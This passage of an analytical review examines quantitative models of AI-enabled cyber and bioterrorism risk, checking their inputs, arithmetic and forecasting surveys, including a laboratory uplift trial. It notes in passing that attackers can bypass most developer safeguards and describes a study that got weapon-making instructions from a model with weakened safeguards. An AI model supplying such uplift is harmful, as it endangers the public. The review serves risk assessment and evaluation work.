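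The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently ignored, and another gave the same answer for all the tasks linked to a factor.

Barrett et al. also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement into account. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have adjusted their ranges for disagreement while others hardly did, but the simulation weights all experts equally.

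The five simulated experts for the other eight scenarios ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Cybench score also defines the October 2025 case. Barrett et al. wrote a bias into each expert's description. The defensive security specialist, for instance, makes conservative estimates of attackers' abilities. The differences among the experts therefore depend partly on the prompts, and their agreement is weak evidence that real specialists would agree.

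The two panels can be compared on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because both panels started from the same baseline and a step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.7 at most. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage have no such limit, and they are multiplied together. If the simulated experts' estimates of these three quantities were each 70% lower than the human experts', their total would be 37 times lower even if the two panels agreed on every probability.

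The comparison doesn't show which panel is closer to the truth. The human average lies above the middle half of its own distribution, so a minority of very high draws strongly affects it. Barrett et al. say the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk. If so, the error could affect all eight scenarios that have no human panel.

The simulated experts also gave lower estimates for some harder tasks than for easier ones, although their instructions said that the AI system could solve the easier tasks too. The total risk based on the human panel's estimates rose steadily with task difficulty. But the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give higher estimates for harder tasks, and some pilot participants had reported a similar pressure.

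Both panels assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI system. Barrett et al. describe how the model could include the probability of getting past a developer's safeguards, but they leave it out because determined attackers can currently bypass most of them. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the probability is 100%.

### Results, and what the attributions leave out

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for AI that saturates the benchmarks.

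In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' most likely number of criminal groups rose from 10 at baseline to 12 with the October 2025 systems and 18 in the saturated case. Attempts per group rose from 200 to 215 and then 250. The chance of running malicious code went from 50% to 61% and then 60%. The most likely total loss was $103 million a year with the October 2025 systems and $196 million in the saturated case. The uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the difference between them. In the October 2025 case, 90% of simulated results lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion, and in the saturated case between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

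In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to the October 2025 systems. Barrett et al. give two reasons. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the expert expects an increase.

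Under the PERT formula, an estimate's mean can fall even when its most likely value rises. In an invented example, the baseline is between 1 and 40 criminal groups, with 10 most likely, so the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, or 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract more criminals might raise the most likely value to 11 but give a range of only 8 to 15. The mean is then 11.2, and the model shows a fall in the number of groups. Barrett et al. found that individual factors also fell in this way in the scenarios for data theft, stolen logins and traffic flooding, but increases in other factors outweighed the falls. The width of the simulated ranges may therefore have reduced the uplift in some of the seven scenarios where losses rose.

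In the Shapley results, the factor with the largest share varies by scenario, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker. Barrett et al. also divided the change in the success rate among the steps of an attack. The most influential steps were getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network and the final disruption.

In the ransomware model, the experts could change the success rates of only those kinds of step, because Barrett et al. reduced the workload by not asking about any probability that was already 85% or higher at baseline. This choice of questions ruled out a contribution from the other steps.

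The Borgonovo indices, which concern uncertainty, also show that none of the four main factors alone explains most of the spread in total risk. Barrett et al. conclude that all four contribute to a similar degree.

Neither analysis separates data from judgment. Regrouping the Shapley shares by source would attribute all of the logarithmic change from the baseline to judgment, because every estimate of uplift came from human experts or from a language model answering in their place, and the benchmark scores only selected among those estimates. The Borgonovo indices likewise describe the spread of ranges that the authors, the experts or the language model supplied.

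### Has the saturated case arrived?

The "state of the art" in these models dates from October 2025, and part of it was already out of date then. The public BountyBench results did not include newer systems, so Barrett et al. say they probably underestimated the uplift. Cybench scores were rising quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had solved about 20% of the tasks, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the October 2025 results no longer describe the tools available to attackers.

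Whether the saturated results now apply depends on conditions that differ sharply between the benchmarks. The hardest Cybench task in the models ranks 38th of 42, so a system that solves about 90% of the benchmark would reach it under the simplest of Barrett et al.'s conversion rules. The hardest BountyBench task ranks last, and a system reaches it by adding up the ranks only if it has solved all 47 tasks. The scores in Barrett et al. are too old to show whether any current system meets both conditions. A system could easily meet the Cybench condition but not the BountyBench one. In the ransomware model, the estimates for encryption and damage would then come from the saturated case, while the estimates for the number of groups and their attempts would come from a lower point on the curve.

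Once a system saturates both benchmarks, the calculated loss would stay the same however much AI improved, because the experts gave no estimates for AI beyond the hardest tasks. Murray and colleagues linked risk to benchmarks partly so that later updates would need less work from experts, but that advantage lasts only as long as the benchmarks have tasks left to solve.

### A version that could learn from incidents

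Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a Bayesian network that would correct expert estimates with data. The network would count each estimate as a number of imaginary observations, with a higher number for a more confident expert, and then update it with records of real events.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of getting into a company's network at 60%, with a weight of 20 attempts. This is equivalent to seeing 12 successes in 20 attempts. If investigators later record 30 successes in 100 real attempts, the new estimate is (12 + 30) ÷ (20 + 100), or 35%. With a weight of 400 attempts, the same record would lower the estimate to only 54%.

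An overconfident expert could therefore keep an estimate from changing despite good evidence. The ransomware panel gives some reason for concern, because several members seem to have set the width of their ranges with little regard for how far their estimates were from their colleagues'.

Jackson and colleagues' phishing example shows what kinds of data such a network could use. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary phishing. That click rate is a measured proxy. An industry group's count of phishing attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, is an observed frequency. Neither figure measures how much AI adds to losses, because a click is only the start of a fraud and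 the industry count covers phishing with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the industry may overstate threats in its reports to increase demand for security products. The same risk applies to the vendor data in Barrett et al.'s baselines.

They suggest testing a finished network on new incidents, such as the largely automated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, to see whether it would have predicted them from earlier data. Murray and colleagues suggest a simpler check for their own method, which is to review any model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage if yearly loss figures show no effect. Yearly losses could reveal a large error in the total, but not which factor was wrong.

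## The bioterrorism models, where almost no events have been observed

The harm in Righetti's model is an epidemic that an individual or a group of up to five people starts on purpose. An epidemic here means an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Nobody has yet caused one deliberately, so Righetti had no equivalent of the yearly ransom payments that people who model ransomware can compare their results with.

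The model multiplies six inputs:

people × share able to make a virus × share who get past controls × share who try in a given year × chance of an epidemic × deaths

The baseline is the risk without further AI progress. The main AI scenario assumes that AI systems can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack, and that nobody has added safeguards in response. The median yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) in the baseline to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) in the AI scenario. Expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

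Earlier research had covered only the beginning of this chain. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed trials in which people gathered information or planned an attack with or without a language model. One had 45 participants and another had 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using the model. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. They also found no empirical study that connected access to information with the later steps of an attack, and called for analysis of the whole chain. Righetti provides such an analysis, but has to estimate most of the later steps by judgment.

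### The evidence behind each input

Righetti runs the multiplication separately for biologists with doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering ("science graduates" below), and everyone else.

| Input | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main evidence | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Degree statistics and wealth surveys | Counts with stipulated adjustments |
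| Able to make a virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert panels, error rates in other skilled work | Elicited estimates and reference-class figures |
| Get past controls | 67% | 26% | 26% | Other terrorist plots and crimes | Reference-class figures |
| Try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Other terrorist plots and violence | Reference-class figures |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Private conversations with experts | Stipulated value |
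| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics | Reference-class figure |

The last column describes the evidence, but Righetti made the final choice in every row. An appendix to the model calls each overall estimate a "subjective judgement".

Degree statistics support the number of people in only the first two groups. For everyone else, Righetti assumes 4 million people per year of age in the United States, about twice the number who earn a bachelor's degree each year.

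Righetti found no public experiment on how well non-experts do this kind of laboratory work, and used three substitutes to estimate ability. A panel of 12 experts, reported by Rose and colleagues, gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success and novices 0–5%. Answers to the survey by Williams and colleagues implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for science graduates. Error rates from other skilled work gave 13% and 0.02%.

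The last pair of figures shows how sensitive such calculations are to the error rate. If a procedure has 100 actions and an expert gets each one wrong 2% of the time, the chance of a faultless run is 0.98 to the power of 100, or 13%. For a novice who gets each one wrong 8% of the time, it is 0.02%. A fourfold difference in the error rate therefore produces a more than 500-fold difference in the chance of success. Righetti uses these figures only as a rough check and points out that treating steps as independent makes success look too unlikely, because someone who has completed ten hard steps is probably good at the eleventh.

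Ability also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of those still trying give up each time the effort doubles, so 32% of people who put in one month would continue to three months and 8% to a year. The estimate is based on case histories of terrorist plots and on the survey, with dieting trials and New Year's resolutions as a rough comparison.

The share who get past controls accounts for practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection by the police. In a database of terrorists who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals (21%) who pursued biological agents obtained them. Righetti takes an upper bound from 23 elaborate heists, of which 18 succeeded, and a lower bound from 32 plots against US presidents, of which two injured their target. These cases suggest roughly 20% for the general population,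 but Righetti argues for a higher figure because anyone who has already mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually capable.

The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is the hardest input to check. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, and rounding it up to 20% raises the headline number by a quarter. Survey respondents split into two camps on whether a suitable virus exists. Righetti gave their answers little weight, relied heavily on private conversations, and left out details that might help an attacker. Withholding those details is justified, but readers have to take the figure on trust.

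Estimates of deaths, by contrast, can draw on records of natural epidemics going back to 1600. But the average depends on a judgment about the largest epidemics. Most of the distributions Righetti compared had averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The records also cannot show whether a deliberately started epidemic would resemble a natural one.

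### How many people would try

Righetti counts someone as trying if they spend at least a month of a given year on making a virus to cause an epidemic. No one has counted such people, so any estimate of the rate has to use data on people who did something else.

The closest record is again the weapons database, which lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people who pursued biological agents other than toxins. If half of them had a science degree, there were 6.5 cases in 30 years among some 21 million science graduates, or about 0.01 per million graduates a year. This figure could be too high because many of these people may never have wanted to cause an epidemic, or too low because the database misses plots that the police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. Righetti assumes that the two errors roughly cancel.

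The second error could be large. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which would be at least 30 times the rate of known incidents.

Righetti also compared epidemic terrorism with other violence. Each year, about one in 3 million commercial pilots deliberately crashes their aircraft, and about one in 66 million US adults commits a public mass shooting. Righetti considers epidemic terrorism more than ten times rarer than either, but about as common as plots to assassinate a US president. Another method takes the number of people whose beliefs might justify causing an epidemic, judged partly from the size of online communities, and multiplies it by the share of other extremists who turn to violence.

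| Source of the rate | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Weapons database, science graduates | 0.01 |
| Case-by-case review of past plots, science graduates | 0.002 |
| Plots against US presidents, as given in the main text | 0.1 |
| Plots against US presidents, as given in the appendix | 0.0025 |
| Extremist beliefs, US adults | 0.0005 |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters, non-experts | 0.1 |
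| Conclusion of the appendix | 0.001 |
| Value in the model, science graduates | 0.03 |

The two figures for presidential plots come from the same 32 cases. The appendix divides them by an average of about 175 million adults over almost 80 years, which gives one plot per 400 million adults a year. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million, which looks like a slip and is about 30 times too high.

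The model's value of 0.03 is therefore higher than every rate in the table except the survey's, which Righetti treats as an upper bound, and the one that appears to be wrong. It is also 30 times the appendix's conclusion of 0.001. Among 20 million science graduates, 0.03 per million means three attempts every five years, and 0.001 means one every 50 years. A higher value may be right if most plots never become public, as the ricin example suggests. But then the estimate depends mainly on a correction for missing cases, and nobody has measured how many are missing.

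Righetti sets the rate ten times higher for biologists with doctorates than for science graduates, because the biologists are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. The main precedent is Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Recomputing the headline

One row of the published table has the wrong label. Righetti's summary describes the third input as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and the appendix overview uses similar words. But the main text defines it as the share who succeed, and only that definition fits the results. If 67% of the biologists and 26% of the others were caught, the model would contain about 300,000 people able to carry out an attack, rather than the 89,000 Righetti reports.

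The value for people without doctorates also varies. It is 33% in the summary and 26% in the detailed tables, and at one point in the text it increases to 50%. The table below recalculates the headline figure from the published point values, applying Righetti's changes for the AI scenario one at a time.

| Change | Yearly probability, using 26% | Yearly probability, using 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% | 0.17% |
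| Science graduates' ability rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 0.57% |
| Biologists' ability rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else's ability rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% | 0.81% |
| Willingness doubles among people without doctorates | 1.1% | 1.4% |

With 50%, the baseline would be 0.20% and the AI scenario 2.0%.

Greater ability alone raises the risk to 0.7% or 0.8%. The rest of the increase, almost half in percentage points, comes from the assumption that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely. On a logarithmic scale, this assumption accounts for 26% of the change if it is applied last, as in the table, and 12% if it is applied first.

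The two inputs with the most data, the number of people and the deaths per epidemic, are the same in both scenarios, so they contribute nothing to the increase. Righetti stipulated every change in the table.

Most of the uncertainty also comes from judgment. Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. If the published ranges for this group are roughly lognormal and independent, the share who would try contributes about 61% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk. The number of biologists and their ability contribute about 15% each.

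### Why the simulated results are lower

Righetti's headline numbers are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation and are slightly lower than the products of the point values. Some point values lie above the middle of their range. For example, the point value for science graduates' ability is 1%, but the midpoint of its range (0.1% to 4%) is 0.6% on a logarithmic scale.

A further scenario, in which AI also helps to discover new viruses, supports this explanation. In it, Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic from 20% to 30%, an increase of half, but the simulated yearly probability rises by only 24%, from 1.05% to 1.3%. That is close to the 22% rise in the logarithmic midpoint of the input's range, which changes from 10–40% to 10–60%.

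Combining the three groups has the opposite effect. Their median probabilities of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three combined is 1%. When distributions have long upper tails, the median of a sum is usually higher than the sum of the medians, because there are more chances for one of the groups to have an unusually high value.

The difference is larger for deaths. Multiplying the point values gives about 4,000 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 in the AI scenario, twice Righetti's figures. The figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic appears to be a mean, because a lognormal distribution with the published range of 0.1 million to 10 million has a mean of 2.7 million and a median of 1 million.

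The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are medians, although Righetti calls them expected deaths, which would be means. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply means about four times as high, near 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. On the same assumption, the mean yearly probabilities would be about 0.35% and 2.6%.

The choice matters for policy. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and compares the result with the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework, which includes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Using the means would raise the value to more than $400 billion with the same inputs.

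### From a hypothetical trial to the whole world

The rise in science graduates' ability from 1% to 11% comes from an experiment Righetti imagined. In it, 100 graduates have three months, a budget and a working laboratory to produce a virus about as complex as influenza. Those with the latest AI succeed 10 percentage points more often than those with the internet and AI systems like the best of 2023. Active Site's real trial found no significant benefit, so the 10-point gain applies to a possible future system.

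Even a trial with exactly that result would cover only one of the three groups. Righetti doubles the biologists' success rate, reasoning that an AI system able to help science graduates this much would also help biologists, though by a smaller factor. The note explaining the changes gives no reason for the tenfold increase among everyone else. If only the trial result were applied, the headline figure would be about 0.5% instead of 1.1%.

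The 1% baseline also allows for people who give up early, but the AI scenario adds the full 10 points from a three-month trial. Righetti estimates that only 32% of people who put in a month would continue for three. If only that 32% gained the 10 points, science graduates' average ability would rise by about 3 points and the headline figure would be about 0.7%. This may be too low, because AI could help some people succeed sooner and encourage others to continue.

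The scenario also assumes that AI can help science graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. Yet the model leaves the share of people who get past controls unchanged. Righetti argues that two effects roughly cancel out: AI improves people's planning, but those who succeed in the laboratory thanks to AI are less exceptional than those who would have succeeded without it. That is plausible, but it means the planning score, one of the scenario's two assumed test results, changes none of the numbers in the model.

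### The reviewers' estimates

The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed a draft gave their own values for each input, then an overall estimate that could differ from the model's. Their median yearly probability was 0.1% at baseline (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% in the AI scenario (0.1% to 3.3%). Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, and Righetti acknowledges that this could have anchored them. The medians also hide wide disagreement, since some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. The survey by Williams and colleagues is a more independent check because its respondents had not seen these estimates, but it covered a broader set of epidemics.

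The reviewers' comments are more informative about willingness. One reviewer considered increasing it in the AI scenario but decided this was "too speculative". On the baseline, four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalized, but the model uses the opposite view, which two reviewers supported.

This disagreement affects the baseline much more than the AI scenario, because most of the baseline risk comes from biologists with doctorates, while most of the risk in the AI scenario comes from people without doctorates. If those biologists were only as willing as science graduates in each scenario, the baseline would fall from 0.16% to 0.05% and the AI scenario from 1.1% to 0.9%. The risk would then rise almost eighteenfold from the baseline to the AI scenario, instead of sevenfold.

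If the model instead uses the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million for everyone without a doctorate, and AI still doubles that rate, the probability rises only from 0.12% to 0.28%. The same assumed advance in AI therefore multiplies the risk by about 2 or by about 18, depending on which of these willingness figures a reader accepts.

### A rate borrowed from mass shootings

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, start with an AI system's answers instead of a population of possible attackers. They asked a small, openly available language model with weakened safeguards for instructions on making several weapons, split each answer into steps, and estimated the probability that each step would succeed.

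Their program does this by finding the 20 most similar entries in a collection of earlier results. Kim and Potluri tested the program on benchmark questions, where it gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones. The probabilities are therefore measured proxies for whether a novice could carry out a step. They indicate only whether the step resembles text that tends to be correct.

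The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is the product of the step probabilities. Multiplying it by the average number of casualties in past attacks gives a score per incident, and multiplying that by a number of incidents gives a yearly total:

sarin: 0.82% × 2,315 casualties = 19 per incident; × 30 incidents = 568 a year

anthrax: 1.18% × 49.6 casualties = 0.6 per incident; × 30 incidents = 17.5 a year

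These totals aren't comparable with Righetti's deaths, because casualties include the injured, who make up 84% of the casualties in the sarin attacks.

The 30 incidents come from an FBI report on active shooters. Kim and Potluri describe the figure as the number of mass murders in 2017. Using it means assuming that as many people would attempt a sarin attack each year as commit mass murder. The anthrax total uses the same 30, so adding the two totals would count the same attackers twice.

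Kim and Potluri's own historical data suggest a much lower rate. They list five major sarin attacks since 1975, or about one every ten years, which would reduce the sarin total from 568 casualties a year to about 2. That rate is probably too low for the model, because the list omits failed attempts and the model's success probability applies to all attempts. But neither this rate nor the higher one includes people who would try to make sarin with the help of AI. Righetti uses mass shootings more cautiously, as an upper limit that epidemic terrorism should fall well below.

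The success probabilities are uncertain too. Two raters with doctorate-level training put the chance of success at 0.5% for sarin and 16.5% for anthrax. With their figures, the yearly totals would be about 350 casualties for sarin and 250 for anthrax, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 32.

Kim and Potluri state that a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1%. This applies when some probabilities are too high and others too low, but their average is correct. If the program overestimated the probability of every step in a 20-step procedure by 10%, the errors would multiply and the score would be 6.7 times too high.

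They recommend treating the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates and consider them more reliable for judging safety measures. The borrowed rate doesn't change the percentage by which a safeguard reduces risk. If a safeguard halves the score per incident, it also halves the yearly total, whether there are 30 attempts a year or one in a decade.

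## What happened when a laboratory trial tested the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked specialists and generalist forecasters for the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak. In the second survey, it also asked them to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, then asked for the risk again after they learned the result. Their answers show how much a measurement can change the judgments behind a headline risk estimate.

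### The 2025 survey

The first survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covered 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. Respondents also estimated the risk if AI systems reached each of 13 capabilities by early 2026. For several capabilities, the median was about 1.5%. One of those capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

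All of these figures are respondents' estimates, and so are the survey's figures for countermeasures. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and at 0.4% if developers also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Respondents judged the effect of these measures without a trial of either.

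At least one of the 13 capabilities in the survey arrived much sooner than respondents had expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts thought AI would reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virology team by April 2025, and AI had probably reached a second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

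Someone who imagines AI passing the virology test years ahead of schedule may also infer that AI is advancing quickly in other ways. Part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% could reflect that inference rather than the danger of the tested skill, so replacing 0.3% with 1.5%, as a literal reading suggests, would be too simple.

The second survey suggests that the virology result changed forecasts little. Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The first panel had associated a result like o3's with a fivefold increase in risk. The two surveys used different panels, so the comparison is loose.

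### The trial

o3 was also one of the systems in Active Site's trial, which tested whether such scores translate into practical help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

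Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

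| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row is the main result, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. It represents four people with language models and five without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

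The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the success rate they observed in the internet-only group, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. It estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, participants with language models were also more likely to reach the step. The Bayesian model updates a prior on observed results, which the simulations in most AI risk models do not do, but it covers only success at laboratory tasks.

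The table also shows that models can underestimate overall success when they multiply the success rates of separate steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes success on the whole sequence as the product of success on each task. If the tasks were independent, the three internet-only rates would multiply to 1.2%, or about one person in 76. Five of the 76 succeeded, because people who managed one task were much more likely to manage the others. Multiplying the separate rates would therefore have given an estimate too low by a factor of more than five.

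The trial left out several parts of an attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project, and the virus was simpler to make than influenza. On the other hand, they may have used the AI badly. Four in ten of those with language models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, argues in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, that such trials measure a system's abilities and its users' skill together. They may therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

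### What the forecasters had predicted

The 77 respondents had predicted a median success rate of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with language models. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists predicted 30% and 40%, although they knew the most about the work. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences noisy.

The forecast for people with language models was much less accurate than the forecast for the internet-only group. A success rate of 27% would mean about 21 successes among the 77 people with language models. If that were the true rate, four or fewer successes would occur about once in a million trials. If the true rate for the internet-only group were 12%, as forecast, five or fewer successes among 76 people would occur about 9% of the time.

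The forecasts also imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore did not firmly refute the prediction of how much AI would help novices relative to the internet, although it did refute the prediction of how many would succeed with AI. Most of all, the forecasters misjudged how hard the work is for a novice, with or without AI.

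### From 0.3% to 0.2%

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Only part of this small fall is due to the trial. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and their answers moved closer together. The starting figure is also slightly uncertain. Parry and colleagues give 0.3% as the first median for all 77 respondents, but a footnote seems to assign 0.3% to the 65 who answered twice and 0.2% to the full group. At this level, a few people's answers can change the median by a tenth of a percentage point.

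One explanation for the small change is that respondents relied mainly on their prior beliefs, and the first-round forecasts give this some support. A quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. The lower and upper quartiles therefore differed 200-fold, whereas the trial changed the median by a factor of 1.5.

The revisions also show no sign that the people with the most to learn from the trial changed their minds most often. People who predicted the trial badly had more reason to revise their views than people who predicted it well. Yet six of the 15 most accurate respondents lowered their risk forecast, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. The median forecast of the most accurate group fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger relative drop than in the full sample. Fifteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the most accurate may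 still have been surprised by the result.

### How large should the update have been?

The other explanation is that a small update was correct, because the trial bears on only part of the risk. The question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, including attacks by people who need no help from AI. The trial left out everything an attacker must do before and after the laboratory work. It also did not study biologists with doctorates, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

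A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of a respondent's risk that comes from novices doing laboratory work with AI. Let *r* be the new estimate of those novices' success divided by the old one. If everything else stays the same, then:

new risk = old risk × (1 − s + s × r)

For a respondent who expected 27% success and fully accepts the observed 5.2%, *r* is 0.19. The results below assume a starting risk of 0.3%.

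| Share of the risk from AI-assisted novices | Risk after the trial |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.24% |
| 41% | 0.20% |
| 62% | 0.15% |
| 100% | 0.06% |

A respondent who attributed about two-fifths of the risk to AI-assisted novices should have lowered the forecast to 0.2%, the observed figure. That share is defensible, given how much else the question covered. Halving the forecast would require a share of 62%. Even a respondent who attributed all of the risk to such novices should have lowered the forecast only to 0.06%, still above the first-round forecasts of at least a quarter of the panel.

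To make a larger update, respondents would therefore have had to believe that most of the risk came from novices with AI, that success in the trial was proportional to success in a real attempt, and that AI in 2028 would help novices little more than AI in 2025. A different trial could also have justified a larger update. A trial large enough to rule out a doubling of success would have provided stronger evidence that AI helped little, and one that included trained biologists would have covered more of the risk.

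Expected progress in AI does not explain these respondents' forecasts for 2028, although it is in principle a good reason not to lower such a forecast on the basis of 2025 systems. After seeing the result, their median prediction for a repeat of the trial was 7% success with language models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They expected AI in 2030 to help novices less than they had originally expected AI to help them in 2025. By those forecasts, most of the downward revision in novices' success should also apply in 2028.

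Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what the outbreak risk would be if a 2026 repeat of the trial produced various results. If 5% of participants succeeded in both groups, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, it was 0.7%. At 50% success, it was 1.3%.

These three answers nearly fit a straight line. A fixed risk of 0.2%, plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed, gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. The fixed part can represent accidents and attackers who don't depend on AI. So the panel treated laboratory skill as relevant but did not expect a fivefold gain in one step to multiply the total risk by five.

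But on that line, a panel that expected 27% success should have started at about 0.7% and cut its forecast by more than half when the result was 5%. The panel actually started at 0.3%. The line describes results in 2026 rather than 2025, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent, since the median respondent may differ from one question to the next. Even so, the mismatch suggests that many respondents did not derive their first risk forecast from their view of what novices could do. They may have started with a general sense that such outbreaks are rare and adjusted it only when a question drew their attention to laboratory skill.

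Both explanations are therefore partly right. The trial's narrow scope justifies an update of roughly the observed size, but neither the trial nor any other data establish the forecasters' starting estimate. Outbreak records won't establish it soon either, because decades without an outbreak would hardly distinguish a risk of 0.3% a year from 0.2%.

### Trials on newer systems

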